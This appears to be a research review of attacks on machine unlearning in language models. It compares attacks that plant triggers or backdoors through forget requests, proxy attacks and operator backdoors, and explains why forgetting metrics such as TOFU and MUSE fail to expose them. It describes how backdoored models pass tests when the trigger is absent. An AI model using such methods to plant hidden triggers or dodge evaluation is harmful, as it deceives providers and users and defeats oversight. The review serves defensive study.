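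Yang and colleagues tested the attack on six classification datasets, covering sentiment, news topics, offensive language and whether a sentence answers a question. With 15 clean examples and their poisoned copies, attack success rates on GPT-2-XL and GPT-J-6B ranged from 99.1% to 100%, and accuracy on clean text fell by at most 0.3 percentage points. An earlier prompt-tuning attack on GPT-2-XL reached 93.2% on the question-answering dataset, QNLI, but cut accuracy from 80.9% to 52.1%, roughly the level of guessing. The new attack also worked on Gemma-2B and Llama-2-7B. With only four clean examples, its success rate on GPT-J-6B stayed above 94% on the four datasets tested.

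They also added the parts of the loss separately. The table shows the results for GPT-J-6B on QNLI and a dataset of abusive tweets. Success rates are in percent, and drops in accuracy are in percentage points.

| Loss | ASR, QNLI | Fall in accuracy, QNLI | ASR, tweets | Fall in accuracy, tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 77.48 | 5.15 | 97.27 | 6.30 |
| Basic and unlearning | 88.84 | 0.54 | 98.63 | 0.50 |
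| Basic and contrastive | 99.78 | 0.97 | 100 | 0.55 |
| All three | 99.80 | 0.30 | 100 | 0.10 |

The unlearning part mainly protects accuracy on clean text, and the contrastive part does more to strengthen the trigger. "Unlearning" in this table includes the term that preserves predictions on clean text, so the experiment doesn't show how much the forgetting itself contributed. The models also only had to choose among fixed labels, so the experiment didn't test whether a trigger could make a model write a particular claim.

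### How close has an outside requester come?

No published experiment up to November 2026 appears to show an outsider using the forget set alone to implant a trigger of their choice, tied to an output of their choice, in a model that writes free text. Li and colleagues published a review that month of backdoors created or activated through unlearning, and their language-model example was the attack by Shang and colleagues. Several other attacks meet some of these conditions.

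| Attack | What the attacker controls | Can they choose a trigger? | Can they choose the output? | Type of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shang and colleagues | The whole unlearning run | Yes | Only the forgotten material | Free text |
| Yang and colleagues | The prompt tuning | Yes | Yes | Fixed labels |
| Ren and colleagues | The text of the forget set | Yes, common words | No | Free text |
| Chen and colleagues | The selection or text of the forget set | No trigger | Yes, for chosen inputs | Mainly sentiment labels, with written reasoning |
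| Liu and colleagues | Part of the training data and later removals | Yes | Yes | Image classes |

Ren and colleagues come closest to planting a hidden trigger. In their attack, the requester repeats certain words in the forget set, and those words later trigger false claims of ignorance or made-up answers from the model. If any triggered malfunction counts as a backdoor, an outsider has already planted one. But they chose common words to disrupt ordinary users, while a hidden backdoor needs a trigger that other people seldom type.

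The proposed mechanism also suggests why the requester can't choose what the model does instead. GA works through a forget-set sentence one token at a time. If the sentence is about the author of a particular book, the model has seen only a few ordinary words when it reaches the title. GA lowers the probability of the title after those words, so they become part of the signal to forget, but the loss doesn't specify what should replace the title.

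When GA makes a word less likely, the probabilities the model already gives to other words largely determine what replaces it. Suppose the text to be forgotten contains a trigger followed by the word $y$. A GA step applied directly to the scores that the model converts into probabilities lowers the score of $y$ by $\eta(1-p_y)$ and raises the score of every other word $k$ by $\eta p_k$, where $\eta$ is the step size and $p$ is the word's current probability. The score of an alternative with a probability of 0.08 therefore rises four times as much as the score of one with a probability of 0.02.

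Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2026) use the same calculation in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* to explain why a defender who applies GA to remove a known backdoor from a text classifier may only redirect the trigger to another class. With two classes, making one less likely necessarily makes the other more likely, so an attacker could choose the result by suppressing the class they don't want. This doesn't work on a model that writes free text, because suppressing one token leaves tens of thousands of others that could replace it at each step.

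The requester also struggles to confine the change to triggered prompts, because they can't add examples to the retain loss as Shang and colleagues did. Ren and colleagues point out that the provider's retain set may not contain the requester's chosen words. Unlearning could then damage the model's responses to prompts containing those words, but this doesn't teach the model a particular response.

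Gradient matching could in principle provide the missing direction, because the attacker can include prompts with a trigger in the loss. Liu and colleagues optimised a loss of this kind for image classifiers, under simpler conditions. For a language model, the forget set would have to make a whole sequence of words more likely on triggered prompts, leave responses to other prompts unchanged, and keep doing both through dozens of updates. Chen and colleagues showed that optimised text in a forget set can change chosen answers, but only for 20 inputs and without a trigger. The lack of a demonstration is therefore weak evidence that the attack is impossible.

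An attacker who could plant training data as well as submit unlearning requests would have an easier task, but the plant-then-delete attack that Zhao and colleagues published in July 2026 targeted image classifiers, not language models.

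## Does preference-based unlearning resist these attacks better than gradient ascent?

Gradient ascent (GA) is easy to attack because its forget loss doesn't limit how far the model drifts. A provider worried about accidental damage would more likely choose negative preference optimization (NPO), whose updates shrink as the forget-set answers become unlikely.

Researchers disagree about whether negative preference optimisation (NPO) counts as preference-based. Dang and colleagues group it with preference methods, from which it derives. Ren and colleagues treat it as a variant of gradient ascent and reserve "preference-based" for methods that train the model to give a preferred reply, such as "I don't know". NPO's gradient supports the second view.

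### What the NPO weight changes

Let $r$ be the probability that the current model gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability that the original model gave it. For one example, the loss that Zhang and colleagues introduced is

$$\ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{original}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta > 0$ controls how quickly the push weakens. The original model doesn't change during the run, so $\nabla r = r\,\nabla \log p_\theta$. Differentiating the loss then gives

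$$\nabla \ell_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\beta r^{\beta-1}\,\nabla r}{1+r^{\beta}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

GA minimises $\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, so its gradient is NPO's gradient without the fraction. At the start of unlearning, $r$ and the fraction both equal 1, so NPO's first forgetting step is identical to GA's. An attacker who plans a request by gradient matching at the original weights therefore arrives at the same request for both methods.

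The weight then falls, to about 0.24 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $r = e^{-20}$. For a 40-token answer, this value of $r$ means that a typical token is still 61% as likely as before unlearning. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the weight stays close to 1 and NPO turns into GA.

For a rough estimate of how much this slows the run, suppose that each GA step lowers the log-probability of a forget-set answer by 1 and each NPO step lowers it by the current weight, with $\beta = 0.1$.

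| Total fall in log-probability | GA steps | NPO steps | NPO weight at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 10 | 14 | 0.54 |
| 20 | 20 | 42 | 0.24 |
| 40 | 40 | 288 | 0.04 |

Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for a simple logistic model. The weights move away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps under GA, and in proportion to the logarithm of that number under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget-set inputs are nearly orthogonal. A malicious requester has reason to choose examples that reinforce one another, so the theorem may not cover such requests.

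The optimiser also affects the step length. Zhang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each gradient by a running average of its size. When all the weights shrink together, this division should restore part of the lost step length.

For the attacker's loss $A$, the earlier formula for a single step becomes

$$A(\theta') - A(\theta) \approx \eta\, \nabla A \cdot \Big(\sum_{i \in D_f} w_i\, g_i - \lambda G_r\Big)$$

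where $w_i$ is the NPO weight of example $i$. The weights are always positive, so NPO can shrink an example's contribution but never reverse it. This limits how far a request can push the model without choosing a safer direction. When the weights differ, the update leans towards the examples that the model is slowest to forget, which could help or hinder an attacker who planned for GA.

NPO may have one advantage. As its weights on the forget examples fall, the relative influence of the retain term grows, reaching about four times its starting level at a weight of 0.24. Later steps might then repair answers that earlier steps damaged, if the retain set contains related examples.

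### The same proxy requests under both methods

Li and colleagues provide the clearest comparison, running their proxy attack under both GA and NPO. The attack damages a model's knowledge of one subject by making it unlearn others that overlap with it. The table shows how far factual-correctness scores fell, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Targets | Target, GA | Target, NPO | Unrelated, GA | Unrelated, NPO |
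|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | General facts | 0.344 | 0.357 | 0.172 | 0.117 |
| Llama | Medical terms | 0.325 | 0.388 | 0.073 | 0.043 |
| Llama | Demographic groups | 0.569 | 0.536 | 0.093 | 0.083 |
| Qwen | General facts | 0.145 | 0.155 | 0.077 | 0.087 |
| Qwen | Medical terms | 0.242 | 0.358 | 0.050 | 0.080 |
| Qwen | Demographic groups | 0.276 | 0.273 | 0.054 | 0.059 |
| Average | | 0.317 | 0.345 | 0.087 | 0.078 |

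NPO damaged the targets slightly more on average, but most of that difference comes from medical terms in Qwen. NPO also removed more of the proxies, which the request named. Their scores fell by an average of 0.307 under NPO and 0.266 under GA. For each point the proxies lost, the targets lost 1.12 points under NPO and 1.19 under GA, so the two methods were about equally vulnerable for a given amount of forgetting.

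NPO prevented some of the most extreme drift. For general facts in Llama, the average penalty per token on the model's earlier answers about unrelated subjects was 30.7 after GA and 3.3 after NPO. For the targets, the penalty was 78.7 after GA and 21.0 after NPO, but the target scores were almost the same, at 0.498 and 0.485. An answer can become wrong long before the penalty reaches 21, so preventing further drift doesn't keep it correct. For medical terms in Llama, however, the targets' penalty was higher after NPO than after GA.

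### Longer runs

Li and colleagues also varied the number of passes through the forget set, using a subset of the demographic targets in Llama. The resulting figures aren't comparable with those in the table above.

| Fall in score | GA, 1 pass | GA, 8 passes | NPO, 1 pass | NPO, 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 0.066 | 0.855 | 0.087 | 0.784 |
| Requested proxies | 0.033 | 0.800 | 0.078 | 0.720 |

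Performance on the targets and proxies got worse together under both methods, so a provider who stops early protects the targets mainly by failing to carry out the request. NPO did less damage to unrelated subjects, whose scores fell by less than 0.10 throughout, but by as much as 0.135 under GA.

NPO's stability could even make the targeted damage worse by encouraging longer runs. When Zhang and colleagues had a model unlearn 1% of TOFU's fictitious authors, GA's forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then collapsed, while NPO's reached a plateau and stayed there. A provider using GA has to stop early to keep a working model, but one using NPO has less reason to, even though the damage to an attacker's targets may still be growing.

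Ren and colleagues found a similar link in their attack, which uses altered requests to turn common words into triggers for unlearning behaviour. During training, the model started to fail on forget-set questions and on ordinary questions containing those words at about the same point, between steps 10 and 20. Stopping early would therefore not have kept the intended forgetting while avoiding the triggered failures. They also suggest that more training steps strengthen the attack, because the attack harmed NPO more when the request covered 10% of TOFU than when it covered 5%. But the larger request also contained more altered text, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of steps.

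### Training the model to answer "I don't know"

Another option is to train the model to answer "I don't know" to each forget-set question. This involves no gradient ascent, and the loss has a minimum. Ren and colleagues tested it alongside NPO and gradient difference, which is gradient ascent with a retain term. The table shows how well the resulting models reproduce correct answers to ordinary questions that contain the attacker's words, after an honest unlearning request and after a malicious one.

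| Model and share of TOFU removed | Gradient difference | NPO | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 5% | 0.662 → 0.236 | 0.741 → 0.552 | 0.649 → 0.354 |
| Llama, 10% | 0.683 → 0.160 | 0.732 → 0.217 | 0.496 → 0.164 |
| Mistral, 5% | 0.462 → 0.183 | 0.551 → 0.243 | 0.469 → 0.193 |
| Mistral, 10% | 0.405 → 0.056 | 0.556 → 0.012 | 0.437 → 0.192 |

All three methods failed to resist the attack. The average score fell by 0.394 for gradient difference, 0.389 for NPO and 0.287 for "I don't know" training. The fall was smaller for "I don't know" training partly because it started from a lower score than NPO. The NPO models still had the highest average score after the attack, at 0.256, compared with 0.226 for "I don't know" training and 0.159 for gradient difference.

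NPO's scores after an attack ranged from the best to the worst. They also depended on how the provider updated the model. In a test with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged, malicious requests cut the score from 0.737 to 0.093 with gradient difference, from 0.723 to 0.345 with NPO, and from 0.655 to 0.379 with "I don't know" training.

Training a model to give a fixed reply doesn't teach it which words in the question should prompt that reply. Zhang and colleagues observed that models trained this way tend to say they don't know the answers to common-sense questions, even when the unlearning request was honest. The fixed reply may also give an attacker a predictable output, which GA and NPO do not. An attacker who turns a word into a trigger can expect the model to respond to it with the provider's refusal.

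### SimNPO

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, criticise NPO for measuring progress against the original model. Every example starts with the same weight, however well the model knows it, so NPO does little to control the early steps. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the loss and adjusts for the answer's length. In its usual form, it multiplies the GA gradient by

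$$\frac{2}{|y|} \cdot \frac{q^{\beta}}{1+q^{\beta}}, \qquad q = p_\theta(y \mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer and $q$ is their typical probability. With $\beta = 2$ and two answers of equal length, one with $q = 0.9$ gets about five times the weight of one with $q = 0.3$. The first step is no longer the same as GA's, but an attacker who has the model's weights can calculate these factors and include them in the plan.

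Fan and colleagues report that SimNPO gives better forgetting and general performance than NPO. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), however, found that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original model and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain term.

It is unclear whether anyone has tested a malicious request against SimNPO. The nearest evidence comes from honest unlearning runs by Dang and colleagues, who inserted one term from the forget set into unrelated multiple-choice questions. They tried two retain losses, both penalising departures from the original model's predictions. The table shows how far accuracy fell relative to the original Zephyr-7B model; a fall of about 58% would reduce it to the level of guessing. The preference method in the last row, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the model to prefer "I don't know" to the forget-set answer.

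| Forget loss | Fall with KL retain term (%) | Fall with squared-error retain term (%) |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 50.9 | 27.8 |
| SimNPO | 44.4 | 47.9 |
| DPO with "I don't know" | 31.8 | 58.4 |

Changing the retain term reversed the ranking of NPO and DPO, so a provider who compared only the forget losses could easily rank the two methods wrongly.

### Attacks on representation misdirection

Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes activations on forget-set text towards a random vector instead of using the GA gradient, but Chen and colleagues still succeeded against it with selected requests. They attacked ordinary language models trained on TOFU, aiming only to ruin the answers to chosen questions. On Mistral-7B with RMU, degradation was close to 1, meaning the model reproduced almost none of the reference answers, compared with about 0.38 when random examples were removed. If an answer originally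 matched 90% of its reference, it would match about 56% after a random request and almost none after the selected one.

RMU's random target suits this attack, which only had to destroy answers. The provider draws the random vector, so a requester can influence which text the model unlearns but would find it harder to control what the model outputs instead.

Shang and colleagues compared RMU with NPO in their operator's backdoor attack, where higher scores with the trigger mean a more successful attack.

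| Test | RMU, no trigger | RMU, with trigger | NPO, no trigger | NPO, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, accuracy (%) | 31.58 | 58.13 | 29.07 | 38.65 |
| MUSE-Books, verbatim recall | 10.87 | 67.33 | 0.02 | 90.71 |
| MUSE-Books, questions | 27.48 | 44.83 | 24.42 | 55.52 |
| MUSE-News, verbatim recall | 22.65 | 33.60 | 0.82 | 40.69 |
| MUSE-News, questions | 42.07 | 43.72 | 51.76 | 58.94 |

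On WMDP, the trigger restored about three-quarters of the lost accuracy under RMU but only a quarter under NPO. NPO's apparent resistance may reflect general damage to the model, since a trigger can't easily restore an answer if the model has also lost the abilities it needs to produce it. Even without a backdoor, NPO cut the model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 58.48% to 48.01%, while RMU left it at 57.46%.

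The ranking was the opposite on the books and news articles. Shang and colleagues describe NPO as the leading method on MUSE and RMU as the leading method on WMDP, so the backdoor worked better with whichever method suited the task. An operator who wants to plant a backdoor can also choose the unlearning method, so the other method's resistance offers little protection.

### What the comparison allows

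These studies cover different combinations of attack and unlearning method. In the table below, "yes" means the attack did the intended damage in at least one reported test, and a dash means the study reported no test.

| Attack | GA, with or without a retain term | NPO | RMU | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common words as triggers | Yes | Yes | – | Yes |
| Damage through overlapping subjects | Yes | Yes | – | – |
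| Ruined answers to chosen TOFU questions | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Reversed sentiment with supporting reasons | Yes | – | – | – |
| Operator's backdoor | – | Yes | Yes | – |

No family of methods has been shown to be safe, and the results don't support ranking the families. The studies assume attackers with different powers, and their scores measure different things. Even when researchers tested two methods on the same request, they didn't match how much each made the model forget, so a method could look safer just because it unlearned less.

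Chen and colleagues reported the sentiment reversal only under GA, but the simplified calculation above suggests when it might also occur under NPO. If a model gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, its log-odds must fall by 2.2 before the wrong verdict becomes equally likely. If the log-odds fell a tenth as fast as the log-probability of the forget-set answers, reaching that point would take 22 steps under GA and about 51 under NPO. If they fell only a hundredth as fast, it would take 220 steps under GA and billions under NPO. NPO may therefore stop a request that barely shifts the targeted verdict, but only delay one that shifts it more strongly.

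## Why do tests of forgetting miss the change?

Since no unlearning method has proved safe against these attacks, a provider would have to rely on tests of the finished model. The standard tests measure whether the model has forgotten the forget set and whether it still works in general. A model can pass both after a successful attack.

### How the scores work

TOFU's main score depends on whether a model still prefers the right answer to wrong ones. For each forget-set question $q$, Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 paraphrase the correct answer and write five false answers in the same style. If a fictitious author writes historical fiction, for example, a false answer might say romance. The *truth ratio* is

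$$R(q) = \frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} P(\hat a_j \mid q)^{1/|\hat a_j|}}{P(\tilde a \mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

where $\tilde a$ is the paraphrase, $\hat a_j$ is a false answer, and the exponents adjust for the number of tokens in each answer. A ratio near 0 means that the model strongly favours the truth.

A model that never saw the forget set may still find some answers more plausible than others. Maini and colleagues therefore calculate the same ratios for a model fine-tuned only on the retain set. They compare the two models' ratios with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both models' ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good forgetting. Before any unlearning, the value for Llama-2-7B on the 10% task was about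 $2 \times 10^{-19}$.

A high p-value is weak evidence of a match when the forget set is small. TOFU's 1% task has 40 questions, and at that sample size the gap must reach about 0.3 before the p-value drops below the usual threshold of 0.05. With 400 questions, a gap of about 0.1 is enough. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that forget quality depends heavily on whether the reference is the original answer or a paraphrase.

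Lee and colleagues use simpler measures for most of MUSE. They score overlap between texts with ROUGE-L, which is higher when more words appear in the same order in both texts.

| MUSE score | What the tester does | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim recall | Gives the model the start of a forget-set passage and compares its continuation with the original | Little overlap |
| Knowledge recall | Asks questions about the forget set and compares the answers with reference answers | Little overlap |
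| Privacy leakage | Tries to tell forget-set text from similar text that the model never trained on | The same result as for a retrained model |
| Utility | Asks questions about the retain set | High overlap |

The formula for privacy leakage is

$$\text{PrivLeak} = \frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{unlearned}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{retrained}}}$$

The AUC is the probability that the test ranks a random passage from one group above a random passage from the other. At 0.5 the test can't distinguish the groups, and near 0 or 1 it separates them almost perfectly. On the news articles, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.47. An unlearned model with an AUC of 0.70 would score +49%, because the removed text looks abnormally unlikely, which reveals that the model was once trained on it. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying test can give quite different results on different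 random samples.

The retrained models' scores also show that zero is the wrong target for recall. These models scored 20.8 for verbatim recall and 33.1 for knowledge recall on the news articles, and 14.3 and 28.9 on the books. Gradient ascent (GA) and negative preference optimization (NPO) without a retain term scored 0 on all four, but they also scored 0 for utility, meaning the models could no longer answer questions about the retain set either.

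### Damage outside the sampled questions

Tests of forgetting cover the forget set and a fixed sample of other questions, often with a general benchmark such as MMLU, so they miss changes in the answers to any other question. When Li and colleagues used GA to attack Llama's knowledge of demographic groups, the average score fell from 0.787 to 0.382 for the proxies named in the request and from 0.743 to 0.650 for unrelated subjects. A provider who checked only those subjects would conclude that the unlearning had worked with a modest loss of other knowledge. But the score for the attacker's targets, which belonged to neither group, had fallen by 0.569.

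Including the targets in a large benchmark would barely help. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, 60 of them about the damaged subjects, and the average score on those 60 falls by 0.57. The overall mean falls by

$$\frac{60 \times 0.57}{10{,}000} \approx 0.0034$$

Legitimate unlearning with representation misdirection (RMU) lowered Zephyr-7B's MMLU score three times as much, so a drop of this size would give a provider no reason to investigate.

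TOFU's utility score partly guards against dilution because it is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, three measures on each of three datasets (the retain set, real authors and world facts). If eight of the nine are 0.8 and the other is 0.1, the harmonic mean is 0.45, while an ordinary mean would be 0.72. But each of the nine is an average over many questions. If all nine are 0.8 and an attack then reduces every score on one author's 20 questions to zero, in a retain set of 3,600 questions, utility falls only to 0.7985.

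Some newer evaluations add questions close to the request. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, divide the test material into the forget set, neighbouring text from the same field, and general text. They used RMU to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Llama-3.1-8B and measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable to the model. Perplexity rose about 10,000-fold on the forget set and 100-fold on the neighbouring text, but did not change on general text from Wikipedia. Testing only the forget set and general text would have made the removal look precise.

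*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports a similar problem with an earlier evaluation that tested retention on the same questions used in training. The researchers asked new questions that were progressively less related to the removed topic, and found that models that did well on the earlier evaluation had lost much more than intended. They also asked questions that share only a word with the topic. For a model that had unlearned the Challenger space shuttle disaster, one such question was about the depth of the Challenger Deep, part of an ocean trench.

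Questions like these should catch damage near the request, and the shared-word questions could catch some accidental triggers. They are less suited to detecting the proxy attack, because Li and colleagues' proxies often had little in common with their targets by name. A provider who chose neighbouring subjects by topic could easily leave out the subjects under attack.

### Prompts without the trigger

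If a model has a backdoor, even a tester who asks about exactly the right subject can get the same answer that a model unlearned without one would give. The table shows the scores Shang and colleagues reported for the Harry Potter books when the trigger was absent.

| Score without the trigger | Honest NPO | Backdoored NPO | Honest RMU | Backdoored RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recall | 23.93 | 24.42 | 18.70 | 27.48 |
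| Verbatim recall | 0.00 | 0.02 | 6.19 | 10.87 |
| Privacy leakage | −25.07 | −7.94 | 0.82 | −26.33 |
| Retain-set knowledge | 62.59 | 60.47 | 53.37 | 53.91 |
| MMLU | 23.29 | 26.86 | 22.18 | 26.54 |

With NPO, the backdoored and honestly unlearned models differ by half a point in knowledge recall, and the backdoored one has the better privacy score. The gaps are wider with RMU, where the backdoored model has higher knowledge recall and a worse privacy score. However, someone who downloads a model usually has no honestly unlearned version to compare it with. A knowledge score of 27.48 is far below the original model's 45.83, so on its own it would look like ordinary, imperfect unlearning.

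### When the retrained model has the same fault

Several critics of these scores recommend a stricter comparison with a retrained model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that "machine unlearning" should mean only making a model indistinguishable from one retrained on data that excludes a precisely defined forget set. They point out that WMDP measures whether hazardous capabilities are suppressed, not whether a well-defined set of training data has been deleted. They add that some studies use TOFU without its retrained reference model and count any failure to reproduce an answer as forgetting.

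*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) would extend the comparison to a model's internal representations, because traces of the forget set can remain there after they disappear from its answers. The two kinds of comparison can give very different results. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) studied models that process both images and text. Of the models that stayed accurate on the retain set, unlearning moved 78% closer to the retrained model in their scores but 94% farther from it in their activations.

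A retrained model is a sensible standard for privacy, since the person making the request wants the model to behave as if it had never seen their data. It is a poor standard for detecting a malicious request. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights, $\theta_u$ the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ the weights after retraining. The change in the attacker's loss $A$ is

$$A(\theta_u) - A(\theta_0) = \underbrace{A(\theta_u) - A(\theta_r)}_{\text{error of the unlearning method}} + \underbrace{A(\theta_r) - A(\theta_0)}_{\text{effect of losing the data}}$$

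Comparing the unlearned model with the retrained one can reveal only the first part. If the provider unlearns by exact retraining, that part is zero and forget quality is perfect, but the attack can still succeed through the second part.

For example, if an attacker has enough favourable reviews of a film deleted, a model retrained without them will rate the film lower. An unlearned model that now rates the film equally low matches the retrained model exactly. Adding more questions to the test wouldn't reveal the attack, because the two models give the same answer even to the question the attacker targeted.

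The clearest evidence for this comes from plant-then-delete attacks on image classifiers. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System*, exact retraining activated the backdoor, so a retrained reference model would have contained it too. Researchers have tested selected requests on language models only with approximate unlearning, and it is unclear how much of the damage a retrained model would share.

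In the proxy attack, most of the damage probably comes from the unlearning method. There is no obvious reason why a model never trained on text about the proxies would mistake "women" for a film title. A tester could expose this error by asking both the unlearned model and a retrained one about women, but forget quality is measured by comparing the two only on the forget set. Providers of large models would also seldom have a retrained version to compare.

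### Looking for damage in the answers

A provider could instead keep a list of important subjects and ask the model about each one before and after unlearning. Li and colleagues tested this approach on Llama after unlearning with NPO. Their check flagged a subject if its score fell by at least 0.3 and ended at 0.5 or below. Because the judge model scores in steps of 0.5, any fall on a single question meets both conditions.

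| Subjects | Number classed as vulnerable | Not flagged, one question | Not flagged, three questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical terms | 194 | 58 (29.9%) | 16 (8.2%) |
| Demographic groups | 61 | 15 (24.6%) | 3 (4.9%) |
| General facts | 267 | 94 (35.2%) | 49 (18.4%) |

The single question asked what the subject is. The other two asked what category it belongs to and what it is associated with. A drop on any of the three was enough to flag it.

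Li and colleagues classed a subject as vulnerable if its activations overlapped strongly with those of a requested proxy, whether or not unlearning had damaged it. Some of the unflagged subjects may have been unharmed, so these percentages are not the share of damaged subjects that the check missed.

The results for three questions suggest that chance alone does not explain why some subjects go unflagged. If each question independently missed the same share of subjects as the first, three questions would leave between 1.5% and 4.4% unflagged, but the actual figures are three to four times higher. The unflagged subjects could be undamaged, or the damage could appear only in answers to other kinds of question. Telling these possibilities apart would require many more questions about each subject.

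### What a better test would need

A test for malicious requests should compare the model before and after unlearning on subjects outside the request. Su, Shah and Le (2026) made this comparison in *PreUnlearn* for 100 forget sets drawn from ten groups of Wikipedia topics. After GA on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by 9.3 percentage points for the forget sets, 3.6 points for other passages in the same group and 2.9 points for the other groups.

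Nobody had chosen those forget sets to cause harm, so a drop in performance on material outside the request is not evidence of malice, and it may not even be an error. If a novelist has their books removed, the model should probably know less about the film adaptations too. Comparing the model with its earlier version also treats the earlier answers as the standard, although they may have been wrong, and it can't reveal a planted backdoor unless the test includes the trigger.

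The provider should also look at the results for each subject separately. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that damage is concentrated in the retain-set examples whose representations are closest to the forget set, which an overall average would hide. But testing many subjects separately produces false alarms, about 500 for every 10,000 undamaged subjects at a 5% significance level. A stricter threshold would reduce that number, but the provider would then need more questions per subject to detect real damage. An attacker can still target a subject that the provider didn't include.

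Internal measurements can supplement question-based tests without needing a separate question for every fact. Ataee and Triantafillou measure how much unlearning changes the sensitivity of a model's loss to each weight. In the RMU test, this measure changed by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on neighbouring text and 0.24% on general text. With a variant called Adaptive RMU, it changed slightly more on the neighbouring text (6.62%) than on the forget set (6.43%). They caution that such a shift does not prove the model has lost knowledge. The measure also depends on which texts the tester chooses, and averaging over them can hide damage to a single subject.

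To find a backdoor, a tester needs prompts that might contain the trigger. Shang and colleagues recommend testing whether forgotten material returns when possible triggers are added, and publishing the list of triggers tried. The tester knows what output to look for, since this kind of backdoor restores the forget-set answers, but the trigger is much harder to guess. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ possible sequences of five tokens. The search is somewhat easier because the backdoor still works when the trigger's wording changes slightly, but a tester who finds nothing still learns little about phrases unlike those tested.

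A positive result can also mislead, because honestly unlearned models often reveal forgotten material when prompted in unusual ways. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tested four unlearning methods on TOFU's 1% task, and several of the methods had a forget quality above 0.91. A second model rewrote the forget-set questions in eight ways, such as role play and false claims of authority, and revised those that failed. Between 72.8% and 84.3% of the responses leaked forgotten information, compared with 87.5% for the original model. These figures are approximate, since a manual check of ten responses agreed with the automated judge on only seven.

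A tester could distinguish a planted trigger from this ordinary leakage by running the same prompts on a model they had unlearned honestly. A phrase that restored the forgotten text only in the suspect model would be strong evidence of a backdoor. This comparison requires the original weights and the forget set, which someone who downloads an unlearned model may not have.

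## What does the attack need in practice, and how can a provider stop it?

Tests of the finished model can miss a malicious change, so a provider also needs ways to stop a harmful request earlier. An outsider's attack is easiest when five conditions hold:

1. The provider responds to requests by changing the model's weights.
2. The provider unlearns the text that the requester submitted.
3. Nobody checks that the requester has a right to have the data removed.
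4. The request makes up a large enough share of each weight update.
5. The provider releases the new model without testing subjects outside the request.

Some attacks need fewer of these conditions. The proxy attack damages one subject by removing others that overlap with it. It requires only names, so it works without the second condition. In a plant-then-delete attack, the requester did contribute the data, and the backdoor can emerge even if the provider retrains from scratch. A malicious unlearning operator controls the whole process, so people who download the model must rely on wider tests or on measures such as masking the attention sinks.

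### How services handle erasure requests

According to OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask OpenAI to keep their personal data out of ChatGPT's answers. Applicants provide the details to remove, links to chats where those details appeared, their reasons, and proof of identity. OpenAI weighs each case, considering factors such as the person's role in public life, and may decline.

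OpenAI does not say there whether it filters the answers, removes the data before training its next model, or changes the current model's weights. In another document, OpenAI describes the option as removal from "model outputs" and adds that it trains its models to decline requests for certain private information. That description fits a filter at least as well as unlearning. ChatGPT can also search the web while answering, and changing its weights would not remove what it finds there.

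OpenAI's procedure gives an attacker little control because requesters have to prove their identity, and they submit chats and reasons instead of a text to unlearn. OpenAI's description does not cover how it tests a model after acting on a request.

It is also unclear how large a share of an update one request would form. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, and the company completed 739,248 of them at least in part. These figures cover users' data in general and do not show how many requests, if any, concerned what a model had learned. However, they suggest that a large provider would have to process requests in batches. At about 2,050 requests a day, one request of average length would make up about 0.05% of a daily forget set.

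Batching may protect the model less than that percentage suggests. If the provider makes five passes over the whole forget set, it still processes each of the attacker's examples five times, however many honest examples the set contains. The honest requests could cancel some of the attack's effect or cause damage of their own.

The European Data Protection Board's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026) combines findings from 32 data protection authorities on how organisations handle erasure, based on answers from 764 organisations. It lists seven recurring problems, including inadequate staff training and difficulty deleting data from backups. None of the seven is about trained AI models, but one is that some organisations have no documented procedure for handling erasure requests. A small company that fine-tunes a model on its customers'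 data may therefore check requests less carefully than OpenAI says it does.

What a provider does with an accepted request largely determines which attacks remain possible.

| Provider's response | Altered request | Selected or proxy request | Plant-then-delete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters the answers | No change to the weights | No change to the weights | Backdoor stays masked |
| Leaves the data out of the next training run | No effect if the text was never in the training data | Probably a small effect | Backdoor can emerge |
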